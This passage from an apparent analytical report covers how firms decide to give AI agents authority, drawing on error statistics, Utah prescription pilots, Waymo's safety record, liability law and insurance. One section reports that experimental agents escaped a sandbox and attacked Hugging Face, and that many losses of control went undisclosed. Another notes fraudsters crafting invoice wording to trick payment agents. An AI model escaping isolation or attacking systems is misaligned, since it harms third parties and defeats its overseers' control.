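|---|---|---|---|---|---|
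| Pay an ordinary invoice | $2,000 | $15 | 0.75% | 400 | Under two weeks, at 250 a week |
| Change a supplier's bank details | $50,000 | $30 | 0.06% | 5,000 | 19 years, at 5 a week |
| Handle a severe computer failure | $1 million | $500 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 500 years, at one a month |

The wholesaler can use its own records to decide whether to let the agent pay ordinary invoices, but it will never see enough changes of bank details to trust the agent with those. A vendor with 1,000 such customers could collect 5,000 results in a week. Those results would help only if the customers shared them and the agent made errors about as often at each firm.

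Requiring a clean record can also rule out good agents. An agent that gets 0.5% of payments wrong is good enough to work unchecked under the rule, but it has only about a one in seven chance of getting 400 in a row right. If the firm tolerates some errors and counts them, it needs roughly 3,200 payments, or about three months, to have an even chance of showing that the error rate is below 0.75%. Those checks cost $48,000, but each $15 check also prevents $10 of losses on average, so the net cost is about $16,000.

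Firms can also accept less certainty. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence when they test components, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. By that standard, 92 clean payments would be enough. Two wholesalers with the same agent and costs could therefore grant the permission months apart because one is more cautious.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adults who use the app, made by the start-up Nolla Health, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system then chooses from a list of preapproved creams and other topical treatments. It doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe pills. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

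- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. That is action after approval (level 2).
- For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. That is action within set limits, reviewed afterwards (level 3).
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a person.

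The system can advance to the next stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time, causes no serious adverse events, and receives written approval from the state. Accounts differ on the timetable. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians review the second stage daily and the later sample weekly.

If 100 patients had no serious adverse events, the 3/*n* bound would show only that the rate is below 3%. With 500 patients, it would show that the rate is below 0.6%. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still have about a 60% chance of treating 500 patients without an incident. The trial can't rule out rare harm, so Utah relies mainly on keeping *L* small by allowing only low-risk treatments.

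The agreement requirement is a better test. A system that physicians agree with 90% of the time in the long run has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of the first 100. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, and a system with 96% agreement would pass about four times in five.

But an AI that disagrees with a doctor isn't always wrong. In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and a State of Utah briefing reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. A system as good as the doctors who check it could therefore miss a very high threshold.

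Utah sets higher thresholds where mistakes could do more harm. For a pilot in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before the pharmacy gets them. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards and must reach more than 99% before the office allows monthly sampling. This matches the review rule, since a larger loss calls for a lower error rate and a longer record.

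A published schedule doesn't show when a system will reach the last stage. When Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the pilot's first five months of results, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the AI's work. Physicians had agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal recommendations, a rate that would not have met Legion's thresholds.

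The sampling in the third stage can be worthwhile even when checking everything isn't. Suppose the acne system issues 300 prescriptions a month and a physician reviews 30 of them. The physician will miss about nine-tenths of the errors, but if the error rate jumps to 5%, for example after a software update, the sample has a 79% chance of including at least one. The wholesaler could keep checking one payment in ten, at an average cost of $1.50 per payment, to find out whether its agent is getting worse.

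### Rare disasters and self-driving cars

Checking for rarer harms requires a longer record. In the United States, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the clean-record formula to calculate that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

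Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. It would have to drive until 96 people had died, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injured people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show the cars were safe enough before the public began using them.

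Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has now driven about as far as the 275 million miles in that calculation. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo puts this at an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference far too large to be chance. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely meet the 95% standard.

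Regulators therefore let Waymo carry passengers long before anyone could show statistically that its cars killed fewer people. They had to judge safety from more common events, such as minor crashes, and from staged tests. Anyone who used the RAND figures in 2016 to forecast when regulators would allow driverless taxis would have been much too pessimistic.

Waymo chose the human benchmark behind its figures, but an outside study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reported a less favourable result in Austin. A good error rate in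 one city doesn't guarantee the same rate in another, and a vendor's pooled results from many wholesalers likewise don't guarantee the same rate at each one.

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but the department pointed out that its cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The California halt was the company's second on the state's freeways that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

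The ban is compatible with the safety record because construction closures make up a tiny share of miles, so a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. The 3/*n* bound treats every mile as an independent trial, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Likewise, an invoice agent could get 0.1% of all documents wrong but half of the credit notes, which are rare. California withdrew permission only for the kind of road where the problem had appeared, and the wholesaler could do the same for credit notes.

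### Work that a computer can check

If a computer can check every result, each check costs almost nothing and the firm can keep checking indefinitely. It also doesn't need to know the agent's error rate. An agent that gets nine proofs in ten wrong is still useful if a proof checker reliably rejects the bad ones, because the agent can try again. The firm can therefore grant permissions for such work early, while the agent is still unreliable.

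Compilers and automatic tests can show within minutes whether an agent's code runs and does what the programmers asked for. Pan and colleagues found that such quick checks are rare among agents in use. The AI agents handling insurance in their interviews, for example, got feedback only when the company lost money or a patient's approval was delayed. Among the 31 deployed systems whose builders answered the question, 74% relied on people to check results and 42% on fixed rules.

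Tests find only the problems that the people who wrote them thought to look for. In the VentureBeat survey of August 2026, 61% of respondents whose firms test AI before release had seen an agent or other AI feature pass the tests and then fail a customer in the previous year. That figure counts firms with at least one failure, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail. A firm that released 100 features a year, each with a 1% chance of failing a customer, would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Still, the survey shows that passing tests is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with an action that could cause a large loss. Respondents seem to agree. Plumb reports that 30% expected human review to be the fastest-growing part of their reliability budget and 21% chose automated testing, though that gap is small for a sample of 140.

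A proof checker makes this kind of surprise less likely because it examines every step. It can't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted proved, so someone still has to read the theorem's statement, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the need for people to check AI's work will become the main limit on what it adds to the economy. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. More computing power and data push down the cost of automation. The cost of verification is

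*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the outcome to become clear, and *S* is the checker's experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to reveal itself. Waiting is expensive in the model even if the checker spends little time on the task, because someone remains responsible for a mistake that nobody has found yet.

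Hiring more experienced experts may not make checking cheaper. A checker with twice the experience needs half the time, but if the wage is three times as high, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen in the most advanced fields.

A firm will have a task checked only if the check costs less than the most it would pay for safety. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
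|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": agents work and people check | "Runaway risk zone": firms are tempted to use agents unchecked |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human artisan zone": people do the work | "Pure tacit zone": people do the work and nobody can easily judge it |

As automation gets cheaper, more tasks move into the top row. Human checking grows much more slowly, so firms have to check only a sample of the work. Catalini and colleagues also worry that the supply of checkers will shrink, because people learn to spot mistakes by doing the junior work that agents are taking over.

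The simple review rule stops working in the runaway risk zone. A firm can reasonably drop its checks once it has learned that errors are rare, but a firm that drops them because they are too expensive never learns how common errors are. A survey would count the two firms together because both have granted agents the same permission. Permissions could therefore spread quickly in work that is hard to judge, such as corporate strategy, without evidence that the agents are reliable.

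*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is a theoretical paper and doesn't estimate how many tasks fall into each zone. Its central claim is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only while it can't be automated. Once a program can do it, they reclassify it as ordinary work that machines can take over, so verification is bound to look scarce. A forecaster needs to know how fast firms will turn checks into programs, which the model doesn't predict.

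Checking can also come to take less work without additional review, as when Freddie Mac tested its mortgage software on old loans. A wholesaler could similarly run an agent on last year's invoices, where it already knows which payments were wrong. This works only for tasks that leave a clear record of success or failure, and only if the old cases resemble the new ones.

AI gets cheaper every year, so using it to check agents could lower the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues consider this possibility but warn that it can create false confidence, because the checker may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 20 payments in 1,000 wrong and a second AI system generally catches 90% of errors. If the checker is equally good at catching this agent's errors, two wrong payments get through. If the two systems share most of their blind spots and the checker catches only 20%, 16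 get through, although the firm expects only two. Pan and colleagues found that every team they interviewed that used an AI judge also had people review some of the answers.

Shared blind spots are a reason to use different kinds of automated checks, not to avoid automation. A program that compares each bank account with an approved list will not make the same mistakes as a language model reading the invoice. Human reviewers can also share blind spots, for example if they all had the same training.

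Attackers are harder to deal with because they look for the cases that an agent gets wrong. The wholesaler's agent might handle 5,000 honest invoices without a mistake, which puts its error rate on such invoices below 0.06%. But a fraudster who finds wording that makes the agent pay will use it on every invoice he sends. If many firms use the same agent, one successful trick may work on all of them. A weekly payment cap enforced by the bank would limit the wholesaler's loss even if the agent's record was a poor guide.

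## Liability, insurance and regulation

If an AI agent's mistake hurts a customer or supplier, the law determines how much of the loss the firm using the agent has to pay. An AI system owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so that firm, the company that made the system, an insurer or the victim has to cover the loss.

### The firm that uses the agent

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly answered that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket, although another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630 for two flights, and the airline refused a refund. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812, of which C$651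 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He decided the case under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which makes a business liable if it carelessly tells a customer something false and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money.

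The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is famous but carries little legal weight. Small-claims rulings don't bind other courts, and Air Canada didn't submit the fare rules it relied on. Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools.

Software can also commit a firm to a contract. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that nearly every American state has adopted. Under Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms. If the wholesaler's agent orders 1,000 pallets instead of 100, the seller can normally hold the wholesaler to the order. The act lets a person who mistypes an order on an automated site cancel it in some circumstances, but it doesn't give that right to a firm whose own software made the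 mistake. Its drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the rules.

The firm can still argue that the seller should have noticed. In 2017 a trading firm's program sold the cryptocurrency ether on a Singapore exchange at about 250 times the market price, after a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to reverse them. The court judged the trading firm by what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, and nobody had shown that he planned to exploit other traders' mistakes. Someone who sells to an AI agent could probably defend a lucky bargain in the same way.

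People who have no contract with the firm using an agent usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the firm failed to take reasonable care. A firm that never checked its agent's work will struggle to defend itself, while one that tested the agent and limited the payments it could make may owe nothing. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that someone else shares the blame.

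### The company that made it

If the wholesaler's agent pays a forger, the wholesaler probably won't recover much from the vendor, because software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes a business customer at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a wholesaler that pays $6,000 a year for its agent and loses $100,000 would recover $6,000 at most.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) strengthens consumers' claims under the EU's product liability rules and counts software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker stays responsible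 for defects in software updates that it controls, and can't limit its liability to the victim by contract. It can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science at the time.

The directive will do little for the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. A family could claim if an agent deleted its photographs, but not if the agent booked the wrong flights, because that loss is purely financial. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product before supplying it also counts as the manufacturer, so a travel company that rebuilds a general agent may take on its maker's liability.

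A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to bring claims that depend on proving fault. It would have reduced the evidence they needed and let courts presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that the Commission judged governments unlikely to agree and withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Fault-based claims therefore remain under the national laws of the 27 member states.

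| What the agent does | Who loses first | Who may have to repay them |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a forged invoice for the wholesaler | The wholesaler | The vendor, usually up to a contractual cap |
| Orders ten times too much stock | The wholesaler | Nobody, unless the seller should have noticed |
| Gives a customer wrong information about a refund | The customer | The firm that used the agent, if it was careless |
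| Deletes a European family's photographs because of a defect | The family | The maker, even if it was careful |

### Duties to supervise

Some laws regulate supervision before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 of the Act lists what supervisors must be able to do, including understanding the system's limits, overriding its output, stopping it, and staying aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

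Under this requirement, a firm could let a high-risk system act within limits (level 3) without approving every action, if a competent person watches and can stop it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions for police and border control. The high-risk list includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not an agent that pays suppliers.

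The duty for these uses was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it starts on 2 August 2028. The duty was postponed partly because European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Cautious banks may wait for the standards before delegating more credit decisions, but others can use the extra 16 months to delegate without the duty.

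Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), named people in financial firms are accountable for defined areas of the business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps (Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers.

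The FCA doesn't plan a separate AI rulebook. Its July 2026 review of AI in retail finance found the existing framework sound, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. But *The Mills Review* also states that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with that framework or with what the British public would accept. This suggests the FCA would tolerate AI agents acting within limits but resist letting them act without review.

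Australia has similar rules. Its Financial Accountability Regime requires each accountable person at a bank or insurer to take reasonable steps, and Thomsons' *From awareness to action* argues that AI belongs within the regime. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. In its letter to the industry, APRA (2026) asked for human involvement in high-risk decisions and a clear owner for each system from design to retirement. It also criticised checking only occasional samples, because models change over time, and found that few firms monitored theirs continuously. A monthly sample like the one in Utah's acne pilot might not satisfy APRA.

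Personal accountability can keep an agent from getting authority even when the firm would gain from granting it. Suppose an agent that handles loan applications alone would save a bank $1 million a year, with a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million failure. On average the bank would gain $800,000 a year. The manager who signs off would get little of that and might lose their career if the agent failed, so refusing is safer for them. Knowing what counts as reasonable steps would reduce that risk, but the lawyer David Rundle argues that the FCA's recent findings on good practice do little to clarify what it expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Outside finance, most boards don't ask who is accountable before agents go live, according to an Illumio executive interviewed by Zorz.

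### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. That wording matters because California's new statute still lets AI companies argue, among other things, that a harm was not foreseeable.

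California is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, and isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face's losses. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control over agents but disclosed only 27, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the isolation controls, and says it is adding monitoring and tightening internet access. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

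The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement about safety. An order restricting how OpenAI tests agents would probably cost more than either penalty.

No court has ruled yet in the case, which concerns a kind of permission that seemed safe to grant. OpenAI let its agents act freely because they were in a sandbox, like robots behind a fence. If the state wins, companies that rely on a sandbox will have to show that they tested and monitored it.

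### Insuring an agent

A firm that can't afford a rare large loss can pay an insurer to cover it. Most business policies predate AI agents and don't mention them, so neither the firm nor the insurer knows whether they cover an agent's mistakes until someone makes a claim. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

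Other companies sell the missing cover. Munich Re has insured AI makers against poor performance by their models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system does worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, tests agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Such an insurer acts as a private regulator, because it can refuse cover or charge more for an agent that can make payments without limits.

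Insurance for agents is hard to price. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, for example by sending customers' records to the wrong company. The average cost is $5,000 a year. If letting the agent work unsupervised saves $10,000 a year, it would be worthwhile with insurance at about $5,000. But the insurer doesn't know the true chance. If it has watched 1,000 similar firms for a year without a loss, it can conclude from the 3/*n* rule only that the chance is probably below 0.3%. A premium based on that bound would be $15,000, so the wholesaler would refuse to pay it and keep requiring approval.

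After 3,000 clean firm-years, the same bound would justify a premium of $5,000. But insurers can collect those years of data only after firms grant the permission, so some firms have to go first without affordable cover. These are usually large firms that can absorb the loss themselves. Insurers will also find it hard to settle a claim if the firm's records don't show what its agent did.

Many agents can also fail at once. An insurer with 10,000 such customers should expect ten claims a year, or $50 million. If a fifth of the customers use the same model and one flaw affects them all, it faces 2,000 claims totaling $10 billion. Car insurers don't have this problem, because one driver's mistake doesn't make thousands of others crash the same day. The concern is realistic, since APRA found some institutions heavily dependent on a single AI provider. Insurers can cap the total they will pay,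 but that leaves firms exposed to the largest failures.

### When an agent buys something

Card payments already have detailed rules about who bears losses. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder. If someone gives an agent a card number and asks for running shoes, and the agent buys ten pairs, the bank may reasonably treat the purchase as a misunderstanding rather than theft, because the cardholder gave the agent some authority to use the card.

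The card networks' rules divide losses among the businesses. If a thief uses a stolen number online, the shop normally loses the money. If the bank that issued the card confirmed the buyer's identity through an approved procedure, the loss generally moves to the bank. The networks can therefore encourage a technology by changing who pays. In October 2015 they moved losses from counterfeit cards in American shops to whichever of the shop or the bank had not adopted chip technology. Visa counted about 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards just before the change, and more than 3 million four years later.

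Visa and Mastercard both announced systems for agent purchases in April 2025. The agent gets a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder sets. The bank can refuse any payment that exceeds those limits. The token also records what the buyer allowed, which helps to settle disputes. The record helps less when the agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing. The shop has done nothing wrong in that case, so the buyer's best option is often to use its returns policy.

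The wholesaler pays suppliers by bank transfer, which gives it less protection. Under American commercial law, a bank can often charge a business even for a transfer nobody there authorised, if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. If the wholesaler has connected an agent to its account, the agent's transfers are authorised anyway, so the wholesaler will normally have to pursue the forger for the money.

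### Whether liability slows delegation

Clear liability makes a firm more careful about other people's losses. Suppose the wholesaler's agent answers customers' questions, a wrong answer costs the wholesaler $100 and the customer $1,900, and checking an answer costs $15. If the customer can't claim compensation, the wholesaler stops checking once fewer than 15% of answers are wrong. If it has to repay the customer, it keeps checking until the error rate is below 0.75%. The agent's error rate must then be twenty times lower before it may act alone, so it gets that authority later.

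If the vendor is liable to the customer instead, the wholesaler again counts only its own $100 and can delegate early. The vendor then has to charge for the risk or wait until its agent is good enough. It is usually better placed to manage the risk, since it sees the errors of all its customers and can fix them. Uncertain liability may be worse for delegation than either arrangement, because the wholesaler and the vendor might both prepare for the full loss. Many vendors still cap their liability, so for business agents the benefit to users of vendor liability remains largely hypothetical.

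IDx-DR, an AI eye test, is a rare case in which the maker accepted the liability. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

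A family doctor who isn't trained to read retinal images can't check the result, and might fear a lawsuit over a missed case. The maker, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), therefore took responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors and carried malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept such liability. If liability is the main obstacle, the test should then have spread quickly.

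| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | The FDA authorises the test |
| January 2021 | American doctors get a billing code for automated retinal tests of this kind |
| January 2022 | Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, sets a national payment rate |
| June 2023 | Insurance claims under the code reach about 15,000 in total |

The last figure comes from a search of billions of claims in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023), and it includes competing products that used the same code. About 30 million Americans had diagnosed diabetes, so there was roughly one claim for every 2,000 of them, more than five years after the FDA's decision. The mortgage software Loan Prospector spread far faster, reaching 2 million loans a year by its fourth year. Some clinics used the eye test without billing under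 this code, especially before 2021, but there would have to be a great many of them to change the comparison.

Payment was one cause of the delay. Clinics had no dedicated billing code for almost three years, and Medicare then let its regional contractors set the price for another year before it set a national rate of roughly $50. Suppose a clinic spends $20,000 on a camera and installation and keeps $15 from each test after paying the maker and its staff. It would need more than 1,300 tests to recover the cost, which would take more than four years at 300 patients a year. Small factories had the same problem recovering the cost of robots. Clinics also had to train staff, connect the results to patients' records and find specialists for patients referred after the test.

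Wu and colleagues found over four times as many claims, about 67,000, for software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan. A doctor interprets the result and remains responsible. But Medicare paid roughly a thousand dollars for the analysis, hospitals already owned the scanners, and the software could spare patients an invasive procedure. This suggests that payment and existing equipment mattered more than liability, though a comparison of two products can't prove it. IDx's promise may still have been necessary, since some doctors might have refused the test without it, but other obstacles took years longer to clear. The wholesaler may face similar delays if a vendor offers to cover its agent's mistakes while the wholesaler's supplier records are still disorganized.

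## Whether past lags are a guide to AI

Most of the delays in the earlier cases came from people and organisations. Mill owners kept steam engines that still worked, and clinics waited for a billing code. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly, over decades. Others think a capable agent is too different from a motor or a robot for the old timetables to apply.

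### Old statistics in important decisions

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads most slowly where its mistakes do the most harm. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 cases where organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, which they call predictive optimisation. Examples include predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems apply regression, a decades-old statistical method, to a small set of hand-picked variables, and none uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

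Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety concerns, since testers can't easily foresee how a complex model will fail. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor already suspected.

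Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. Newer methods may be rare in these systems because they don't predict people's lives much better than older ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades and evictions for several thousand families, and the best entries barely beat a regression with four variables. Hospitals were already using Epic's tool when University of Michigan researchers reported in 2021 that it performed poorly, so safety concerns had not held it back. Hospitals may have adopted it so readily because it only advised doctors.

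The argument about organisations is stronger. Much of the knowledge in a firm isn't written down, so an agent may have to learn it separately at each firm. Learning from real work is also slow when errors have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make each stage safe before they could gather data from the next.

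Narayanan's slide presentation of the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, adds the case of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan can't identify a skill that explains this. But radiologists do more than read scans, so their jobs could be safe even if software had taken over the reading.

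### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

The 2025 essay claimed that AI's effects would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That is a real concession, though he also argued that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

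Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology but expect human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. None of their four theses includes a number of years, so the paper gives forecasters a reason to look at organisations first, but no date for when agents will get permissions.

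The exception could matter soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's contribution to Anthropic's research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. The estimate measures how fast models improve. Even if it is right, the wholesaler could still take as long as before to trust a model with its bank account.

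### A new machine or a new employee

Software requires far less investment in buildings and equipment than motors did. The wholesaler already has computers, an internet connection and online banking, so a vendor could offer it an agent now. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people won't necessarily use an agent just because it is available, since they still have to change their habits and learn the risks.

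Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made a more radical objection in a December 2025 essay. He thought that people who blamed slow diffusion were making excuses for models that lacked the skills for most jobs. He argued that a model that could do a person's work would be easier to take on than a person, since it could read a company's files within minutes. A firm that had vetted one copy could also start a hundred more without risking a bad hire. Firms hire strangers all the time despite that risk, and American employers hired about five million people a month in 2025. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, yet companies were spending only a tiny fraction of that on AI, so Patel concluded that the models weren't good enough.

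Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He expected AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, though not instantly, because large companies still have to get a new tool through legal and security reviews and persuade managers to pay for it. As evidence of fast adoption, he pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years. Amodei sells AI to these companies, so he has seen their purchasing processes but also has a reason to blame them for delays.

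The comparison with employees also suggests that firms will take longer to let agents act alone than Patel's argument implies. A new clerk at the wholesaler can start work on Monday, but the firm won't let the clerk release $10,000 payments alone that week. It checks the clerk's work for the first few months and then sets a limit. If agents are like new employees, firms will probably adopt them quickly for advice and for drafting work that someone approves (levels 1 and 2), but take months or a few years to let them act alone. That is still much faster than the 35 years it took electric motors to reach half of factory capacity.

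This probation could be shorter for agents than for employees because copies of an agent are nearly identical, so a good record at one firm is some evidence of how the agent will do at the next, while a new clerk has little more than references. But probation could also be longer, because an agent can't be sent to prison for stealing, and a flaw in an agent can affect every firm that uses it, while a clerk's misunderstanding affects only one.

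### Agents that install themselves

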